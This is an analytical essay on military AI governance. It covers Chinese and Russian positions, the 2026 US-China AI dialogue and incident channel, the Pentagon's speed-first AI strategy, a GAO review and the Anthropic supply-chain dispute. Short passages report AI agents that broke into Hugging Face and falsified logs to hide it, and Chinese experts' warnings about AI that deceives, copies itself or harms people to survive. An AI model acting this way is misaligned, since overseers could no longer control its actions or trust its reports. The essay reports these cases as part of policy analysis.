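In December 2021 Li Song, China's ambassador for disarmament, submitted a paper on military AI to a conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. It was China's first position paper on the subject, according to *Proposal made to limit military use of AI tech* (Zhao, 2021).

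In its *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs included "serious harms or even disasters" for mankind among the dangers it named. The ministry asked countries, especially major ones, to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage" and to prevent arms races, strategic miscalculation and "escalation of conflicts". It also said that weapons must remain under human control and that countries should try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time.

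The ministry also asked countries to sort military uses of AI into tiers and to avoid "the premature use of technologies that may cause serious consequences". This comes close to a precautionary rule, but the ministry did not explain how a government would know when using a technology was no longer premature.

China's language on escalation was stronger than anything in NATO's public summary of two months earlier. China attributed much of the danger to states that use a lead in AI to pursue "hegemony", a word its diplomats usually reserve for the United States. It attributed some of the danger to miscalculation between rivals. It did not mention any danger from its own armed forces.

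The paper doesn't bind those forces either. The recommendations cover what "countries" need to do, and the ministry assumed that countries would go on "developing advanced weapon systems". The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) called the paper "gibberish" for roughly this reason. That standard is harsh, since diplomatic position papers don't restrict the governments that submit them. *Behind Beijng's proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, offers a more useful reading, which is that China started the discussion to present itself as a responsible power.

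### Acceptable and unacceptable weapons

In July 2022 China (2022) submitted a working paper on lethal autonomous weapons, which opened by calling AI security "a common challenge for mankind". It divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones and proposed banning the unacceptable ones, which it described by five features:

- they can kill;
- no person intervenes at any point in their task;
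- nobody can stop them once they have started;
- they kill indiscriminately;
- they learn from their surroundings in ways that take them beyond what people expect.

An acceptable weapon could be highly autonomous, as long as people could suspend it at any time and it could comply with the laws of war.

The natural reading is that a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, in which case the ban would cover almost nothing. No sensible commander wants a weapon that kills at random and can't be stopped, because it would threaten his own troops. A drone that hunts for targets for 24 hours and attacks without human approval would not be banned if it had a working off switch. In the United States, the same drone would probably need senior review under Directive 3000.09.

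One strength of the Chinese definition is that two of its five features, the inability to stop a weapon and learning beyond what people expect, directly describe loss of control. The Pentagon, by contrast, removed that phrase from its testing rule in 2023. A government that took those two features seriously would have to test whether its off switches worked under jamming.

### Later Chinese texts

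China returned to the Geneva convention in November 2022 with a paper on the ethics of AI. According to China Justice Observer's *China Submits Position Paper on Regulating AI's Military Applications*, China warned that misuse of AI could have far-reaching effects on national defence, social stability and "even global governance". China asked governments to put ethics first.

The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, is mostly about civilian AI. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes passages in which China proposed a "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" and supported talks on a UN institution to govern AI. On military AI, China repeated its request that major countries be prudent and responsible. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs has since advocated a "people-centered approach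 in military applications of AI", and traces its recommendations to the 2021 paper.

In September 2025 Chinese standards bodies issued a second version of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework. It warns that AI could escape human control and could spread knowledge of how to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. China attributes these extreme risks to the technology itself rather than to a foreign power. But the framework is guidance for civilian developers and users. China's arms control white paper of November 2025 does cover military AI, and lists it with outer space and cyberspace as fields that need international rules.

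| Date | Text | Main dangers | Whom it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Position paper on military AI | Escalation, arms races, premature use | All countries, especially major ones |
| July 2022 | Working paper on autonomous weapons | Weapons that nobody can stop | Parties to the Geneva convention |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Misuse and unequal access | All countries |
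| September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Loss of control, spread of weapons knowledge | Civilian developers and users |
| November 2025 | Arms control white paper | Competition without agreed rules | Other governments and the public |

None of these texts gives a probability, and none is an order to the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The PLA keeps most of its regulations secret, so it may have internal rules on testing and approval that resemble the American ones. But neither foreign governments nor Chinese citizens can rely on rules they have not seen.

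### "Intelligentised" warfare

Chinese military texts start instead with how to win. The State Council wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Xi called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities" at the Communist Party congress in 2022. This kind of war is usually called "intelligentised" in English, meaning that AI is used throughout sensing, planning, command and weapons.

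Individual officers and executives have gone much further than the official texts. In 2016 Chen Hanghui, of the PLA's Army Command College, wrote of a coming "singularity" on the battlefield, when people can no longer keep up with the speed of combat. Zeng Yi, an executive at the state arms maker Norinco, predicted in 2018 that nobody would be fighting on future battlefields. These were personal views, not doctrine, and Zeng's employer had weapons to sell. They do show what people could say in public without contradicting the Party.

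These writers mainly seek an advantage in speed. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says the PLA has sought to use AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries. He worries that wartime pressure could lead commanders to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone has defined which decisions people must make. He also thinks researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and says this work should be done before such an error causes terrible harm.

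Chinese military writers also worry about AI. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, read dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare and reported in 2024 that the writers saw serious technical obstacles, including problems with data, networks and testing. They doubted that the systems would be reliable enough to trust. The PLA's newspaper has argued that AI should support commanders rather than replace them.

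The PLA also has a political reason to want control over AI weapons. It answers to the Communist Party rather than to the state, and its officers must carry out the Party's intentions. A weapon that acts in ways nobody ordered threatens Party control even if it wins the battle. This concern is narrower than a fear for humanity, but it could still lead the PLA to insist on off switches and central approval. It could also have the opposite effect if leaders came to trust software more than their own generals.

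Journal articles are limited evidence because Chinese officers write them partly to get promoted or to win budgets. An author who wants money for testing, for example, has a reason to stress unreliability. Censors also remove some opinions, and readers outside China don't know which.

### Russia

Russia has published even less. Its national AI strategy, which Vladimir Putin approved in 2019 and revised in 2024, concerns the civilian economy. In 2022 Russia's defence ministry adopted a concept for developing and using weapons with AI, and Russian diplomats have described the ministry's approach at the United Nations. Most of what outsiders know about Russia's military AI policy comes from its UN papers and speeches, in which it argues against others' proposals.

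Russia's position on autonomous weapons has changed little. It holds that existing international law is enough and opposes both a new treaty and a moratorium. It accepts that people must stay in control but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. Like some Western supporters of these weapons, it has argued that they could make fewer mistakes than human operators. It wants the discussion to stay in Geneva, where governments decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a result.

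Russia has voted accordingly in the UN General Assembly. China was more cautious and in 2023 abstained on the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons.

Russia's public texts contain little about which extreme outcomes AI could cause outside the nuclear field. Russian diplomats do not deny that machines can fail, but they spend more effort warning that new rules could deprive states of useful weapons. They stress the danger that rivals would use a treaty to restrain Russia. This position has not led to a published rule on extreme risk.

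Russia is at war in Ukraine, where both sides use drones that increasingly rely on software when jamming cuts the link to their pilots. A government in that position gains a lot from autonomy now, while the harm from an accident would come later, if at all. This probably explains more of Russia's position than any theory of AI risk. Russia's secrecy makes it hard to be sure, because a state that had privately adopted strict rules might also keep quiet about them.

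Russia has been more willing to join Chinese-led bodies than to accept new rules. According to *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in The Standard, Russia belongs to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai in July 2026 and which soon had 37 members. The organisation promotes wider access to AI and a say for poorer countries in governing it.

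### What American and Chinese experts have in common

Wasil and Durgin collected public statements by officials, leading academics and company experts to see whether people in the two countries describe the most extreme AI risks in similar ways. For the Chinese statements, they first searched for the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, then searched again using further terms they found in the results, such as "existential risk" and "alignment". Durgin, who is fluent in Chinese, translated statements that had no English version.

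Chinese experts and witnesses before the US Senate have expressed similar fears about AI. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself very quickly, would by default end in catastrophe. Fang Binxing, a prominent Chinese network security expert, warned of AI that harms people to protect its own survival. A Chinese standards committee told providers of generative AI to be careful with models that could deceive people or copy themselves. In testimony to the US Senate, Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei described loss of control and catastrophic mistakes by autonomous systems.

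Chinese officials, however, treated politically forbidden content as a security risk, alongside the kinds of danger that worry Americans. American sources put more weight on a government institute to develop the science of AI safety. China had not yet planned one.

Wasil and Durgin's study can't show how widespread these fears are, and they don't claim that it can. They looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so they were bound to find some in both countries. A search for officials who dismissed such risks would presumably have found some too. They call their method subjective and describe the Chinese scholars who worry about existential risk as an influential minority. Their sorting by country is also loose, since they quote Bengio, who works in Montreal, as part of the American debate.

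The evidence on defence AI doctrine is thinner. Wasil and Durgin left military applications to future work, and none of the Chinese safety statements they quote comes from the PLA. Chinese and American scientists may agree about self-copying software while their countries' armed forces draw opposite conclusions about how fast to field it.

### The incident channel of September 2026

The current talks between the United States and China follow a summit in Beijing in May 2026, where the two countries agreed to resume discussions on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that the talks could give Washington some insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is a good reason for the United States to attend, though it presumably also gives China good reason to be careful about what it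 discloses.

China and the United States held a first round of talks on AI in the United States in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that, according to China's commerce ministry, the talks were part of the two countries' trade consultations. A Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, names the leaders of the talks as Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who both deal mainly with the economy.

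On 25 September, at the end of a summit in Washington, the White House announced a dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese State Council confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which nearly match:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
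| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Donald Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the two governments probably mean the same technology. The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to use the term SI, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but the Chinese text does not use it. If the two sides' accounts differ even on the name, the governments could easily disagree about a vaguer point, such as what counts as an incident, which neither text defines.

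The United States and China differed more in tone than in their texts. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi called for AI to remain "always under human control". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) write in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. They work at the Institute for Security and Technology, which has a project to build crisis communications between governments, so they have some stake in the idea.

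### What the channel would carry

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested what might trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected one trigger to be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the two sides would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said news of an incident involving nuclear command and control should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

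A warning of this kind could prevent a war by telling a rival that an apparent attack was an accident, but it also reveals a weakness. In an invented example, admitting an accident does a government 20 units of harm and a conflict does 1,000. If the rival mistook the accident for an attack, silence would certainly lead to conflict and a warning would prevent it. The government is then better off reporting the accident when the chance of that mistake is above 2%. The chance is lower than that for a crashed shopping site but well above it for an agent loose in a military network, so self-interest favours reporting the worst incidents.

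A government has to know about an incident before it can share a report of it. Triolo pointed out that each country would need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the countries would then need a shared threshold for passing reports on. Even that may not be enough, because AI agents may conceal what they did. VOA notes that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026 tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

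The rival must also believe the warning. A state that had launched a deliberate cyberattack could claim it was an accident, and a few false reports would make the channel worthless. The rival must also answer, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. A channel run by technical staff might survive such a dispute better than one between ministers, though Triolo thinks its durability will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

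The AI dialogue is also vulnerable because it sits under the trade talks. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and a new dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt the work on AI. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent has mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups as possible topics. These are extreme risks, but they come largely from third parties or runaway software, whereas handling provocations between two navies' drones would require a link between military commanders.

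### Shenzhen and the unwritten promise

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

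Bessent gave more than one version of the promise in that interview. He referred first to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions", and later said that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. If the promise covers every decision, it could rule out running an air defence battery in automatic mode, which both countries would want to keep. If it covers only major operations, a single drone could still fire on a patrol boat without approval and start a crisis.

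The Chinese account is more general. Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). That wording might cover weapons but does not mention them. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account does not mention them either, and raises the question of whether approving a whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm each attack. VOA did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement.

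The Biden–Xi understanding of 2024 covered only nuclear weapons, so a shared commitment on conventional operations would extend it. So far, the only evidence of such a commitment is one American official's recollection. Even a firm commitment would not have prevented the near miss over the Chinese ship in the spring of 2026, because people were involved at every step. The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November.

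### Messaging or concern

Strategic messaging is one explanation for the gap between China's cautious diplomacy and its military ambitions. In 2021 China trailed the United States in some key technologies, as it had admitted in its 2017 plan. A state that is behind benefits if the leading state agrees not to seek "absolute military advantage". China's definition of an unacceptable weapon would also require it to give up almost nothing. And China declined to endorse the 2024 Seoul blueprint, even though the blueprint contained much of the language on human control and escalation that China's own papers use.

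The other explanation is that Chinese leaders are worried about the risks but fear they would lose more by slowing down alone. In the two-state race described earlier, each government rushes even though both would be better off testing, so rushing doesn't prove indifference. The civilian safety framework fits this explanation, because warning its own companies about loss of control has little propaganda value for China. The technical complaints in Chinese military journals also fit, as does the nuclear understanding China reached two months after it did not endorse the Seoul text.

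Position papers can't settle whether a government is worried about the risks or only wants to look responsible, because it would publish them in either case. Suppose an observer starts out thinking the two equally likely. Suppose also that a worried government would publish cautious papers with probability 0.95, and one that only wanted to look responsible would do so with probability 0.9. After reading the papers, the observer should put the chance of real concern at 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.9), or about 51%.

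Actions that embarrass or constrain a government are much better evidence that it is worried than its statements are. If a worried government had a 30% chance of reporting an embarrassing military accident and an unworried one had a 5% chance, a single report would raise an observer's estimate that the government is worried from 50% to about 86%. Publishing a binding rule for the PLA that names the officials who must approve a weapon would be similarly informative.

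The two motives can also exist in one government. Diplomats may write papers to embarrass Washington while engineers worry about jamming and generals want faster weapons. Motives can be mixed elsewhere too. Britain's defence ministry warned of existential risk in a strategy that called for adoption "at pace and scale". But the ministry later published a directive that its staff must follow, so outsiders can compare its warnings with its rules.

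## The United States puts speed first, 2025 to 2026

American leaders have been unusually open about which danger they rank first. In a memorandum issued on 9 January, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth told his staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He gave no probability for either kind of risk.

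Donald Trump had made global AI dominance American policy a year earlier by executive order. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which had reported to the deputy secretary, under the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael. Hegseth's AI memo was one of three the department issued on the same day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

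### Seven projects

Hegseth wants an "AI-first" force, and the memo starts with seven "pace-setting projects". GenAI.mil gives commercial AI models to the department's three million staff, Enterprise Agents automates office work, and Ender's Foundry builds simulations. The other four are closer to combat. Swarm Forge tries out new ways of fighting, and Open Arsenal aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Agent Network develops AI agents for decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to destroying it. Project Grant is meant to move deterrence from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure", but a nervous rival could misread that pressure as preparation for an attack.

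Each project had six months to produce a first demonstration, and the same expectations of speed apply to office software and the kill chain.

In the public text, Hegseth never mentions accidents, nuclear weapons or the escalation of a war. A classified annex may cover these subjects. The department's 2018 strategy also warned about falling behind, but it promised research into systems with a lower risk of accidents.

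### How the orders work

The CDAO must get the latest AI models to the department within 30 days of their public release. If testers ran 100 trials a day for those 30 days and saw no failures, they could rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 1,000. If each of the three million staff then asked the model one question a day, it could still give nearly 3,000 wrong answers daily. Most would do no harm, but the false report about a Chinese ship in 2026 apparently began with one analyst using a chatbot.

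Hegseth also ordered staff to eliminate "blockers", in a sentence that lists data sharing, security approvals, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring. He may want to remove whatever slows testing down, such as a shortage of test ranges, or he may see testing itself as an obstacle. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests the second reading. He added that staff should approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war".

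Michael sets up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Most American safeguards on military AI are not statutory, including Directive 3000.09 and the ethical principles of 2020. Hegseth did not say whether the board could bypass the directive's own waiver process. Michael oversees the board as well as the office that fields AI and the division meant to make it responsible.

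Officials also had 180 days, until early July 2026, to start writing "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. Under that term, a supplier cannot forbid a use that the law permits. The law only loosely limits extreme risks, because a lawful weapon can still malfunction or alarm a nuclear rival.

Hegseth measures success by how fast a system is deployed, how much staff use it and how it affects the mission. Future funding will depend mainly on use and mission effect. He did not ask for a count of failures or near misses, so an office that pauses a system to investigate a fault will probably score worse than one that keeps its system running.

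### Is delay the greater risk?

In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue what its makers and users intend. Hegseth may also have meant agreement between offices. In a January speech quoted by KJZZ, he used nearly the same sentence and complained about "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". On either reading, fewer people would check a system before the armed forces use it.

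Part of the claim is hard to dispute. No AI system is perfectly aligned, so a ministry that waited for perfect alignment would never field one, and "not moving fast enough" means moving too slowly by definition. The claim can guide officials only if it tells them how much testing to give up.

The claim that delay is worse than not waiting can be written as a comparison of expected losses, d × D > a × A. Here d is the chance that a delay gives a rival a serious advantage, and D is the harm from that advantage. The term a is the extra chance of a serious failure because the department did not wait, and A is the harm from that failure. If the harms are equal, delay is worse only when d is greater than a. If a failure would do ten times as much harm as a rival's advantage, delay is worse only when d is more than ten times a.

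The value of d is large only if a rival is close enough for a few months to matter, the rival's systems work, and American haste does not cause the rival to hurry too. Hegseth wrote that the United States already leads its adversaries. Such a lead makes a short pause less dangerous, but he did not name the adversaries or estimate the size of the lead.

The size of a depends on what further testing would find. If it would find nothing, skipping it does no harm. Testers usually find common faults early and rare ones late or never, so the first weeks of testing are likely to prevent the most harm.

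How serious the two harms are also depends on whether anyone can undo them. Engineers can correct a supply program that orders the wrong parts, but nobody can undo a missile strike on a passenger aircraft. Lost time may be partly recoverable. If companies release better models every few months, a unit that skips one release can catch up with the next. Lost practice is harder to recover because soldiers need time to learn how to fight with a new tool.

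An invented example shows how these beliefs interact. Suppose a serious failure would do 100 units of harm and each month of delay would do 1 unit. An untested system has an 8% chance of a serious failure, and each month of testing halves that chance.

| Months of testing | Chance of serious failure | Expected loss from failure | Loss from delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 8 | 0 | 8 |
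| 1 | 4% | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2% | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1% | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 |

In the first two months, testing prevents more harm than the delay causes. In the third month the two are equal, and in the fourth the delay causes more harm than testing prevents. Hegseth's claim is therefore false for this system at first and true later. If each month of delay caused 5 units of harm, he would be right to field the system at once. If a failure would do 1,000 units of harm, six months of testing would be best. A single rule can't suit both office assistants and battle management unless their figures happen to be similar.

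Hegseth gives no estimate or range for any of these quantities, though he may have seen classified estimates. But he told his staff to accept the conclusion in advance, which discourages them from checking whether it holds for each system they assess.

### The best case for speed

Newer models may be safer than the ones they replace. Hegseth wrote that they are becoming "smarter and more robust every day". If so, an office that spends two years testing a model leaves its staff with errors that newer models don't make. This argument needs evidence for each release, because a model that is better on average may still have a new fault.

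Ordinary use also reveals problems that trials miss, because thousands of users will try things in a week that no tester thought of. Hegseth wants their feedback "within days not years". He also ordered programme managers to buy systems with replaceable parts, so that engineers can swap a faulty component quickly. For a tool whose mistakes are small and easy to notice, this approach could well produce a reliable system sooner than a long test programme.

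The case for speed is strongest where delay already leads to deaths. A base that is waiting for approval of a new jammer may have no good defence against the next drone attack. In a separate memo on counter-drone systems, signed on 28 September 2026, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Under the memo, lawyers should finish weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. Services may not repeat a safety review unless a material change has created a new risk. When tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials must give interim approval while others complete the paperwork.

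This rule is more careful than the one in January. It tells commanders to compare two risks but leaves the conclusion to them, and the threat it covers occurs often enough for armed forces to keep records of it. The rule still favours approval, because an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force. Hegseth reissued the memo in November, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

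Supporters can also argue that a rival's lead might become permanent. Michael takes roughly this view in GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, saying that "speed defines victory in the AI era". If D is enormous, even a small d can justify haste. But A is also enormous for a system that might help start a nuclear war, so the same reasoning can justify caution. The argument for speed is therefore much stronger for jammers and office software than for Agent Network or Project Grant, whose worst mistakes might first appear during a crisis.

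### Rules that still apply

The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive an act of Congress, so the nuclear policy that Congress set in 2024 still applies. So does a long-standing law that bars major weapons programmes from full-rate production until they have completed operational tests. That law has little effect on a chatbot or planning tool that the department buys as a service.

Directive 3000.09 still governs autonomous weapons. Trump ordered a rewrite in June 2026, and there is no public sign that officials have finished it. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the directive's definitions instead of replacing them. The definitions determine which weapons go to senior review, so a narrower definition of an autonomous weapon could exempt many systems without anyone formally removing a safeguard.

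The department's responsible-AI policy also survives, at least on paper. In May 2021 the deputy secretary reaffirmed the ethical principles and added six tenets, which cover governance, soldiers' trust in AI, the product life cycle, requirements, cooperation with partners and the workforce. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks. Hegseth did not revoke any of this, but he ordered the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his memo, and he redefined "Responsible AI" partly as the use of models free from suppliers' limits on lawful military use.

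### What ten projects can show

On 14 October 2026, GAO, the congressional auditor, published its review of how the department applies this policy. It surveyed ten military services, agencies and commands about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten, which include the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command. The projects included software that recognises targets automatically and AI agents that carry out tasks.

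Four projects had requirements that did not match the tenets and three had uncertain monitoring, but the survey also found some progress. Every organisation had taken at least one step towards the governance tenet, and nine had set up, or begun to set up, oversight bodies in their guidance. Six respondents had identified risks in operational use and four had not, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The four that found none are not necessarily safer, since the other six may have looked harder.

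Some obstacles were practical. The Marine Corps said it could not use the responsible-AI tools on classified networks. The Air Force said that companies disclosed too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models. Without that information, officers will find it hard to judge when a model might fail.

The survey covered only ten projects, which were not chosen at random, so it cannot show how common any of these problems are. GAO reports that the department knew of 378 AI projects in February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher. Even in a random sample, a result of four in ten would be consistent with a rate anywhere from about 12% to 74% across all projects, at 95% confidence. The survey can still show that a gap exists in some projects and help auditors find out why.

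GAO's findings also can't be used to measure the effect of Hegseth's memo. GAO ran its survey from June to August 2025, months before he signed the memo ordering everyone to move faster, so the weaknesses it found were already there. It did update its project summaries until March 2026.

The evidence on staffing is firmer, because it covers the whole Responsible AI Division rather than a sample. In February 2026 the division had filled three of its ten posts, leaving one person for about every 126 known projects. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the reorganisation. As of April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were unfinished. The council where the services share advice on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Staff in four organisations told GAO that during this gap they had run into problems that cooperation could have eased.

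GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter that sets out its duties and meeting schedule, and that it address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed by email but had done neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ. An earlier GAO recommendation, to set a timeline for identifying the department's AI workforce, was also still open.

The department argued in its 2022 plan that trust in AI speeds up its adoption, though Hegseth's supporters might regard the empty posts as bureaucracy that the armed forces can do without. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University takes a view similar to the plan's in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), saying that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". Officers who have seen a system fail without warning may stop using it, which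 would cancel out the time saved on testing.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The "any lawful use" rule led to a public fight with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept "all lawful uses" within three days, according to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared its products a supply chain risk. His chief information officer soon ordered staff to remove them within 180 days.

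The government normally reserves that label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Besides ending a contract, the label restricted the department's other suppliers from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons resembles a precautionary rule, because the company set it without waiting for anyone to measure how often Claude would choose the wrong target. Directive 3000.09 sets a procedure for approving these weapons but does not ban them, so Anthropic's limit was stricter than the government's.

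The government has a serious objection to such limits. Elected leaders, unlike companies, answer to voters for how the country fights. If every supplier had its own prohibitions, a commander would need to know which orders each model might refuse, and might not find out until a battle was under way. The department argued that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths.

A model that carries out a mistaken order can also get people killed. Suppliers know a lot about where their models fail, but a supplier that expects to be punished for setting a limit has less reason to explain why the limit is needed. In a court filing, 17 former national security officials warned that no company could keep its safety commitments if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" led to such a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.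 A government could address both concerns by replacing the supplier's ban with its own test standard for autonomous weapons, written into the contract.

Hegseth relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed about the resulting designations. In August 2026 a federal judge in California rejected one designation, finding that it was invalid under the statute and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

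On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The judges asked only whether Hegseth's finding was reasonable, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. They pointed to an agency where Claude had declined to help researchers, and to a possible operation that Anthropic had said its terms did not allow. The majority held that the law can apply to a supplier that has no hostile intent, but the dissenting judge disagreed.

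Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes two weaknesses in the government's evidence. Anthropic had resolved the refusals, and the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates that changed it. That would be true of almost any AI supplier. Neither court decided whether Claude would be reliable enough to control an autonomous weapon.

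Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The exclusion remains in force unless the court changes the result.

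Michael has described Anthropic's limits more broadly than the court did. On 20 November he told CNBC that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The same article reports that the military used Claude in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed. This suggests that the armed forces found Claude useful or could not replace it quickly, but it doesn't prove that the model was safe for that purpose.

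### Congress, the agent incidents and the accord

In the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year, Congress ordered the department to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including systems that could match people at most mental work, and to report by the end of January 2027. The committee is probably the closest American counterpart to the panel on extreme risks that Whittlestone and colleagues proposed for Britain. The armed services committees' drafts of the act also called for AI governance frameworks and for teams to assess models, according to *Artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power*, from INSS, a research institute at the Pentagon's National Defense University.

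Michael's board cannot waive these duties, because they come from a statute. But the committee that studies advanced AI has no power to stop a weapon, and its report will come about a year after Hegseth told the department to hurry. GAO suggested that Congress also consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI staff and cooperation. Congress would usually put such an order in an annual defence act, such as the one for 2027.

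There is no public sign that the AI agent incidents of summer 2026, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, changed American defence doctrine. The most relevant new text is a software instruction that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, approved on 31 August. It requires developers to treat AI-written code as unverified, record which models they used, and have a person review and approve AI changes to functions critical to safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. MeriTalk describes the instruction as part of a software modernisation programme and does not connect it with the incidents.

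The incidents are still relevant to the 30-day rule because a company may need months to discover that its agents ignore boundaries or hide what they have done. A department that fields every new model within a month could put a flawed one on classified networks before the company finds the problem.

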